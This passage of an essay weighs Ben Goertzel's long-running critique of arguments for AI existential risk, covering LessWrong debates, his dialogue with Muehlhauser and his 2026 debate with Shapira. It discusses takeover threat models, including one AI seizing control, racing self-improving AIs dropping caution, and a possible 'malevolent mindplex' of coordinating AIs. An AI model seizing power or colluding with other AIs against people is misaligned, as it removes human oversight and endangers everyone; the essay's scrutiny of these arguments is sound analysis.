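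He was probably right that this makes goal stability easier, but that doesn't answer the rest of the objection. The Nanny would need to know which technologies to block, which human prompts to obey and when to give up power, and it could enforce its mistakes everywhere. Its design also refers to humanity's "extrapolated desires", roughly what people would want if they thought things through. Goertzel had dismissed as infeasible Yudkowsky's plan to extract something very similar.

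The Nanny also poses a political problem, because somebody would have to build it and the rest of the world would have to tolerate it. By 2026 Goertzel himself thought a benevolent, democratic world government that set the pace of AGI was a pleasant idea for science fiction, and he did not see geopolitics moving that way in the next few years. He was relying on many AIs instead of one.

### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

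The 2010 commenter who doubted that a full proof was possible also argued that open code could make things worse. An AI that improves itself designs a successor, checks that the successor shares its values, hands over control, and repeats. More checking means fewer mistakes, but also more time for something else to go wrong. A single AI could go slowly, because outside disasters such as asteroid strikes and nuclear wars are rare. If its makers publish the code, or somebody steals it, several AIs may be improving themselves at once, and the one that checks least will get ahead. Another participant replied that companies and intelligence agencies already published little or nothing about their code, so outsiders could not tell what safeguards they used.

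Goertzel fears much the same race. He told Shapira he expected AGI to take months rather than a week to pass well beyond human level, and the only reason he gave was that it might be cautious about altering itself. He worried that rival American and Chinese AIs would lose that caution because each would have to self-modify faster than the other. He thinks the most dangerous period is between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people will be trying to use these systems for their own ends. He would rather see groups in every country using them than have Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin each control one.

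That is a reasonable fear, but opening the code does not end the race. It may let thousands more people join, including the nasty people he had worried about in 2010. His comparison with open-source software, where many readers can find and fix faults, works best when there is time for a fix. There may not be time if the first serious fault allows one AI to take over.

Shapira said he would love a decentralised future but found it hard to imagine many players with superhuman AI ending up in balance. Goertzel answered by pointing to the mindplex, the closely joined network of minds he had described to Muehlhauser. Humans have to communicate through slow channels such as speech and email, but AIs could exchange parts of their minds directly. Goertzel also thinks there is a strong mathematical argument that agents who share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents who compete and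 hide things. He therefore expects superintelligences to coordinate much better than human societies do.

This shows at most that the AIs would get on with one another. They might cooperate on something that leaves no room for people. When Shapira asked whether joining selfish AIs together would help much, Goertzel agreed that he was counting on each of them to care about sentient life, and later conceded that there could be a "malevolent mindplex". So the AIs would still need to be given good values, even if they were joined in a mindplex. Asked whether one superintelligence might go rogue, Goertzel said he suspected this was more likely before superintelligence, but that nobody could know what a society of such minds would be like.

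Earlier in the debate, Shapira had offered Goertzel an imaginary dial that would make every research breakthrough arrive in half the time. Goertzel wished the dial could treat developers differently, but said he would turn it up anyway. His own group would speed up along with everyone else, and he thinks it will build AGI first regardless. He also considers a world without AGI dangerous, because people will keep inventing weapons while warlike leaders run major countries. But he says his projects need far more computing power, and he does not aim to raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic. He hopes volunteers and their computers will make up the difference, as they did for the open-source operating system Linux. If they don't, the dial would bring forward somebody else's AGI and give governments half as long to prepare for it.

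### What the book says about current techniques

In a 2025 essay, Goertzel accused Yudkowsky and Soares of "treating beneficial AGI as impossible". A commenter corrected him, pointing out that their book condemns only superintelligence built with anything remotely like current technologies. The book also sets a second condition, that the builders rely on anything like the present understanding of AI. The commenter mostly agreed with the book, arguing that engineers grow neural networks instead of crafting them and cannot align the result well enough.

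The correction is fair, and it narrows the disagreement. Goertzel also rejects scaled-up language models as a route to AGI, partly because he wants a system more capable of deliberately doing good. He could accept much of the book's complaint about how companies train their models and still believe that Hyperon, his own AGI system, would turn out well.

But the book's conditions may still apply to Hyperon. Goertzel told Shapira that a language model could be a valuable component of an AGI, and OmegaClaw already contains one. He wants to replace backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, with predictive coding, but engineers would still be training a network whose workings they had not written. He also has no proof that an AGI near human level would keep its goals, and he expects to learn much of what he needs from experiments he has not yet run. Yudkowsky and Soares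 could reasonably say that he is relying on the present understanding of AI. If Goertzel is right that language models alone will never become AGI, the danger the book describes will come from whoever finds a design that does, and he hopes his own team will find it.

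## How seriously have safety writers taken his critique?

Safety writers agreed most with Goertzel's complaint that nobody had written down a clear argument for the Scary Idea. In his 2010 post, he asked readers to send him a link if he was wrong and promised to revise the post if they did. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, so telling him to read more would not answer his complaint.

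### The search for a link

Some LessWrong readers could not see what was missing. One found this complaint the oddest part of Goertzel's post, because the argument he had pieced together was exactly what that reader had been reading on the site. Another said that if Goertzel was wrong, someone could show it by linking to a single well-structured argument, and that if nobody could, the institute should make writing one a high priority.

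The nearest candidate was Yudkowsky's 44-page paper "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". The person who suggested it admitted that the argument was too large to set out entirely in one paper, and a reader who looked through the paper found nothing much like what Goertzel wanted. Somebody else posted a list of links, but the commenter who had proposed the test had already read nearly all of them and thought they contradicted one another. This commenter added that most people would never read them all, and would then hear that they were unfit to judge. A third suggestion was a two-page conference paper by a participant called Kaj, who explained that it covered only one premise of the argument, how an AGI might become more powerful than humanity.

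On October 31, two days after Goertzel's post, one participant concluded that no such document existed. That was a quick conclusion, but the institute's director more or less confirmed it in 2012.

The same participant noticed people falling back on a weaker claim that seemed easier to defend: even if catastrophe is unlikely, it would be so devastating that we should care about it a lot. Someone objected that the claim means nothing without a probability, since anyone can think of a trillion scary things that might happen.

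Another commenter compared the fallback to an argument in climate economics. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, had shown that once you allow for the possibility that your models are wrong, the expected cost of a disaster can become infinite. For example, if a disaster twice as costly is always half as likely, each doubling adds the same amount to the expected cost, and the total never stops growing. Weitzman concluded that we should spend more on prevention. His critic Jim Manzi replied that by this logic, someone who knew nothing should spend all their money on the risk they understood least. The commenter worried that people could use the same reasoning to justify giving up a useful AI. A defender of the institute answered that it wasn't arguing from ignorance and had good reasons to believe that Friendliness was hard. The commenter accepted this, but it again raises Goertzel's question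 of where anyone had set those reasons out.

The longest list of demands came from a supporter and donor playing devil's advocate, who wanted formulas, independent research and estimates of how likely fast and slow development were. The commenter said that if someone claimed a particle collider would probably destroy the world, we would ask physicists with no connection to that person. An opponent of these demands suspected that meeting them would only produce new ones, and said that people could rationally believe the Scary Idea without convincing every doubter. That is true of a private belief, but it is a poor defence for an institute that wants donations or for supporters who tell other researchers to stop work. On 1 November a poster turned the complaint into a separate LessWrong post, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, which received 36 points.

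### Muehlhauser's admission

After the 2010 post, Michael Anissimov, a long-time member of the institute's staff, offered to write a rigorous argument. He had not done so by March 2012, when Goertzel, still waiting for one, raised the matter in his dialogue with Muehlhauser.

Goertzel also described asking for the argument in person. In 2010 Anna Salamon gave a guest lecture to a class he was teaching at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the random-mind argument. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and she fell back on saying that the risk was not zero, so it was better to be safe than sorry. He reported much the same conversation with five other people from the institute's circle, including Yudkowsky.

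Goertzel would have been happy with a non-mathematical argument like the philosopher David Chalmers's paper on the Singularity, which he found dull but precise. Muehlhauser wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written such a paper ten years earlier. He offered "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which he had written with Salamon, but Goertzel agreed with most of it and had never denied its claim that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything we value.

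Muehlhauser then conceded publicly that although the Scary Idea was a commonly held view at the institute, nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up the arguments for it, or for "whatever I end up believing" once he had tried to formalise them. This was generous, because he was allowing that the argument might not hold up. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response".

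### The argument in four steps

One LessWrong commenter thought it strange that people still called the argument unwritten, and set it out in 2012 in four steps:

1. A hard takeoff will very quickly give an AI godlike power.
2. During the takeoff the AI's goals will become fixed, and nobody will ever be able to change them.
3. Unless those goals include every value that matters to humans, and are right in every other respect, the results will be horrible.
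4. Human values are not a natural category, so an AI has little or no chance of arriving at them unless someone programs them in precisely.

The commenter considered only the first step speculative, and thought that anyone who already expected a hard takeoff should find the rest irrefutable.

Another commenter disagreed, finding the arguments for step 2 questionable and knowing of no impressive technical argument for steps 3 or 4. Many people believe in objective moral truths and expect an intelligent machine to recognise them and feel bound by them. That intuition is hard to refute with a technical argument when nobody has built an AGI.

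The first commenter conceded that steps 3 and 4 were hard to support in this way, but defended step 2, arguing that an AI with vague, drifting goals would at some point see how to build a successor with precise, fixed ones. It would then do so because this would serve the goals it had at the time.

The first commenter also argued that for Goertzel to be right, either goals that start out close to human values must tend to converge on them before becoming fixed, or the range of acceptable goals must be so wide that an AI's makers don't need to be precise. The commenter thought that both were articles of faith. The other pointed to humans, whose brains look like a bundle of learning algorithms that evolution shaped for competition, but who still took up painting and became somewhat friendly. On hearing that this had happened only once, the other commenter joked that Laplace's rule of succession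 gave a two-thirds chance of its happening again. The rule puts the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* trials at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and here *s* and *n* are both 1. The commenter called this application "embarrassingly naive", and it is, because a single case is very little evidence about minds of a different kind.

The four steps are much clearer than a list of links, and they help to show where the disagreement lies. By 2026 Goertzel had come close to accepting the first two, since he expected AGI to become significantly superhuman within about a year and thought a superintelligence could keep its goals stable. Step 3 needs more support than the commenter gave it. An AI that cared about everything people value except, for example, music might create a sadder world without killing anyone. To get from "horrible" to extinction, someone has to show that the likely mistakes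 are far worse than that.

### Did later works supply it?

Muehlhauser had expected good things of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014, but the book did not persuade Goertzel. In his 2025 essay, Goertzel wrote that every idea in it had appeared earlier and more thoroughly in Yudkowsky's writings, though in less formal and academic terms. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, again said that Bostrom had packaged up arguments that Yudkowsky and others had been making for years. But in 2010 Goertzel had asked for someone to put the existing ideas into a clear form, not for new ones, and a formal, academic book was at least a serious attempt to do that. The book made it harder for him to say that nobody had made the argument, though he could still say that the argument was bad.

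By 2025 there was also something close to the single link, a free essay called *The Problem* that takes about half an hour to read. In it, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, argue that AI progress will not stop at human level, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. They conclude that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Goertzel had found no such claim about likelihood in Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper.

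Goertzel's essay that October replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and does not mention *The Problem*. He called the book basically the same story that Yudkowsky had been telling for 15 to 20 years, and by 2026 he was calling its thesis "extremely incorrect". Yet the essay quotes no passage from the book, and its example of a bad argument is the random-mind argument, which he had been hearing since before 2010. He did explain why he rejects Yudkowsky's idea of intelligence, but the essay leaves out Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for thinking that current AI training methods will fail.

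Other critics still share the old complaint. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, wrote that their critics say their work will destroy the world, but there is "no standard argument to respond to". They thought *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came closer than anything else to a canonical case. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader more open to the case had looked forward to a clear explanation of why experts are so concerned but did not find one in the book.

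### What counts as a good argument?

Muehlhauser suspected from the start of the 2012 dialogue that he and Goertzel disagreed about something deeper than AI. Muehlhauser relied on what he called Technical Rationality, which combines logic, probability theory and decision theory with research on how human brains depart from them. Goertzel called himself a huge fan of reason and science, but he thought both had struggled with consciousness and ethics, and that Technical Rationality had no track record.

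Goertzel and Muehlhauser's sharpest exchange was about probability. Mathematicians have shown that anyone whose degrees of belief meet certain conditions must follow the rules of probability theory. One condition, roughly, is that different ways of working out the same conclusion must give the same answer. Goertzel objected that only a mind with unlimited computing power could meet this condition. Muehlhauser replied that probability theory is an ideal, and that science beats faith because it comes closer to that ideal. Goertzel answered that no theorem shows that a mind with very limited resources does best by imitating the ideal, and that Muehlhauser's position was therefore an act of faith.

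Goertzel was right about the theorems, but an ideal can expose mistakes even if nobody can meet it. Someone who thinks a bank is more likely to fail because of fraud than to fail at all has made an error, and noticing it doesn't take much computing power.

The dispute did little to settle the question of the Scary Idea. Goertzel wanted a clear argument of the kind philosophers write, and Muehlhauser agreed that the institute should have one. Both sides could also be accused of inconsistency. The institute promoted rationality but had not written down the argument for its most alarming belief. Goertzel demanded rigour from the institute, but when Muehlhauser called Goertzel's own advice on reasoning vague, Goertzel answered that not everything needs to be precise.

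### Psychic phenomena and the cosmos

In the same dialogue, Goertzel said he strongly suspected that precognition, extrasensory perception and remote viewing exist. He thought parapsychologists had already gathered solid data on these phenomena, but that science in its present form might not fully grasp them. The effects might depend on the wider situation, including the experimenter's state of mind, and nobody knows which aspects to control for. This makes the belief very hard to test, because an effect that disappears under controlled conditions looks the same as no effect.

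LessWrong commenters had already argued in 2010 about what this interest implied about his judgement. One dismissed Goertzel for the same reason they dismissed young-earth creationists, saying that his beliefs had almost no connection to reality. The commenter argued that someone who cannot reach a sane conclusion on one topic is less likely to reach one on others. The evidence came from fifteen minutes of looking around Goertzel's website and included a paper on chance and consciousness. Another commenter, who mostly disagreed with Goertzel, thought it unfair to judge him by a paper from 1996. The first commenter had considered withdrawing the remark for that reason, but thought Goertzel's later papers were not much better.

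A defender said that people on the site who had read a book on psi by Damien Broderick came away thinking the question was still open. The defender argued that if sane people can disagree about something, you have to settle it before using it to question someone's rationality. Goertzel had written a paper that tried to fit psi into an existing interpretation of quantum mechanics without contradicting known physics, but the defender had not read it. A critic, who apparently had not read it either, replied that psi was so improbable to begin with that it would be a mistake not to trust Goertzel less.

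A strange belief is some evidence of poor judgement, but it is weak evidence about a particular argument that readers can assess for themselves. Anyone could check Goertzel's claim that nobody had published a case for the Scary Idea, so it did not depend on his judgement. Muehlhauser, who disagreed with him about psi and much else, said he was right.

Goertzel's language did him more harm in 2012. Muehlhauser said he did not know what Goertzel meant by calling the Mickey Mouse goal "out of harmony with the Cosmos". One reader said the exchange made them think Goertzel was much less likely to be a careful thinker about AI, and that his intuitions were too imprecise even to be wrong. This criticism is fairer than the comparison with creationists, because it concerns a step in his argument.

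Another reader became slightly less confident in a fast rise to superintelligence after learning that Goertzel believed in psi. Goertzel expected such a rise, and it was also a central belief of the institute. A reply said the reader's reaction makes sense if you already knew Goertzel's view on the fast rise, because learning about psi should make his opinion count for a little less. If you hadn't known his view, his agreement should still make you very slightly more confident, since a person with some odd beliefs is not reliably wrong.

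Other commenters blamed the dialogue format. One thought the two sides fundamentally failed to understand each other, and had seen the same thing in Yudkowsky's debates with other people. Another had cringed while reading, planned to offer to help Muehlhauser understand Goertzel, and wondered whether such dialogues should always include a third person to translate. A further commenter suggested the translator might explain that people on LessWrong tend to imagine an AGI as a computer program, while Goertzel imagines at least some AGIs as more like people. The translator could add that, to someone who shares Goertzel's picture, LessWrong users' confidence that every AGI will pursue its goal obsessively looks like an undefended assumption.

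Some readers of the 2010 post thought it sensible. One called it basically reasonable and forgave some overstatement near the end, where Goertzel was parodying his opponents. The reader who had found his complaint about the missing argument odd still thought it reasonable to build AGI in small steps if proving Friendliness turned out to be impossible.

Goertzel also judges people by their background. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on leading AI companies to slow down. Goertzel thought the alarm now deserved more attention because it came from practical people working on real AI systems and not from "obviously ideology-driven extremists". He suspected them of self-interest and elitism but found much of what they said reasonable, including that the field was proceeding without adequate care, which Yudkowsky had been saying for years.

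### Silence in 2025 and a debate in 2026

Searches found no reply to Goertzel's October 2025 essay from Yudkowsky, Soares, other MIRI staff, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz or LessWrong posters. The searches did not cover all of LessWrong or all of Mowshowitz's weekly posts, so they may have missed a short reply there.

Safety writers were discussing the book and its critics. Zvi Mowshowitz published his second long collection of responses, *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and said he would cover later ones outside his weekly posts only if they were very good and raised important new arguments. Goertzel himself had said that the crux of his response was not new. When Barnett and his co-authors published their essay, a LessWrong poster copied it out in *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* and inserted objections into the text. Readers had given Goertzel's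 2010 post similar attention, going through it premise by premise.

Goertzel's 2025 essay did find readers elsewhere. Somebody posted it on Hacker News, a general technology forum. John Clark, who had been on a mailing list with both Goertzel and Yudkowsky in the late 1990s, told a mailing list that he agreed with nearly all of the essay (Clark 2025, *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*). Neither post shows that anyone who fears AI doom reconsidered that view.

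Shapira did engage with Goertzel, debating him for about two hours in 2026. He introduced Goertzel as a pioneering researcher who had helped to organise AGI as a field, and quoted from both the 2010 post and the 2025 essay. He then split the case for doom into two questions, whether a superintelligent AI *can* kill everyone and whether it *will*. Shapira expected Goertzel to agree about the first, and Goertzel went further, saying that an AI would not even need to be superintelligent because buggy code with access to the American military's weapons might be enough.

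Shapira also agreed with much of Goertzel's forecast. Both men think human intelligence is nowhere near the physical limit, and both expect AGI around 2029, followed by a rapid rise to superintelligence. Shapira had expected AGI around 2050 until a few years earlier. In about 2007, Goertzel had said in talks that AGI could arrive in ten years "if we really, really try". Shapira suggested that this prediction was a decade too early. Goertzel answered that the world had not really tried until ChatGPT, and Shapira conceded that this was fair.

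They made less progress when Shapira asked for Goertzel's P(doom), the probability he gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Goertzel said "π percent", because pi is a nice number, and added that nobody has a rational way to estimate it. Shapira asked whether a figure below 0.01% would be reasonable. Goertzel said it might be, but that it seemed optimistic about geopolitics, since other weapons already posed a greater danger than that. He would not say whether civilisation had at least a 10% chance of going catastrophically wrong by 2100.

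His refusal fits his 2010 complaint that the institute called extinction highly likely without showing why. But it also limits his own case, because if nobody can estimate the odds, he cannot show that extinction is unlikely.
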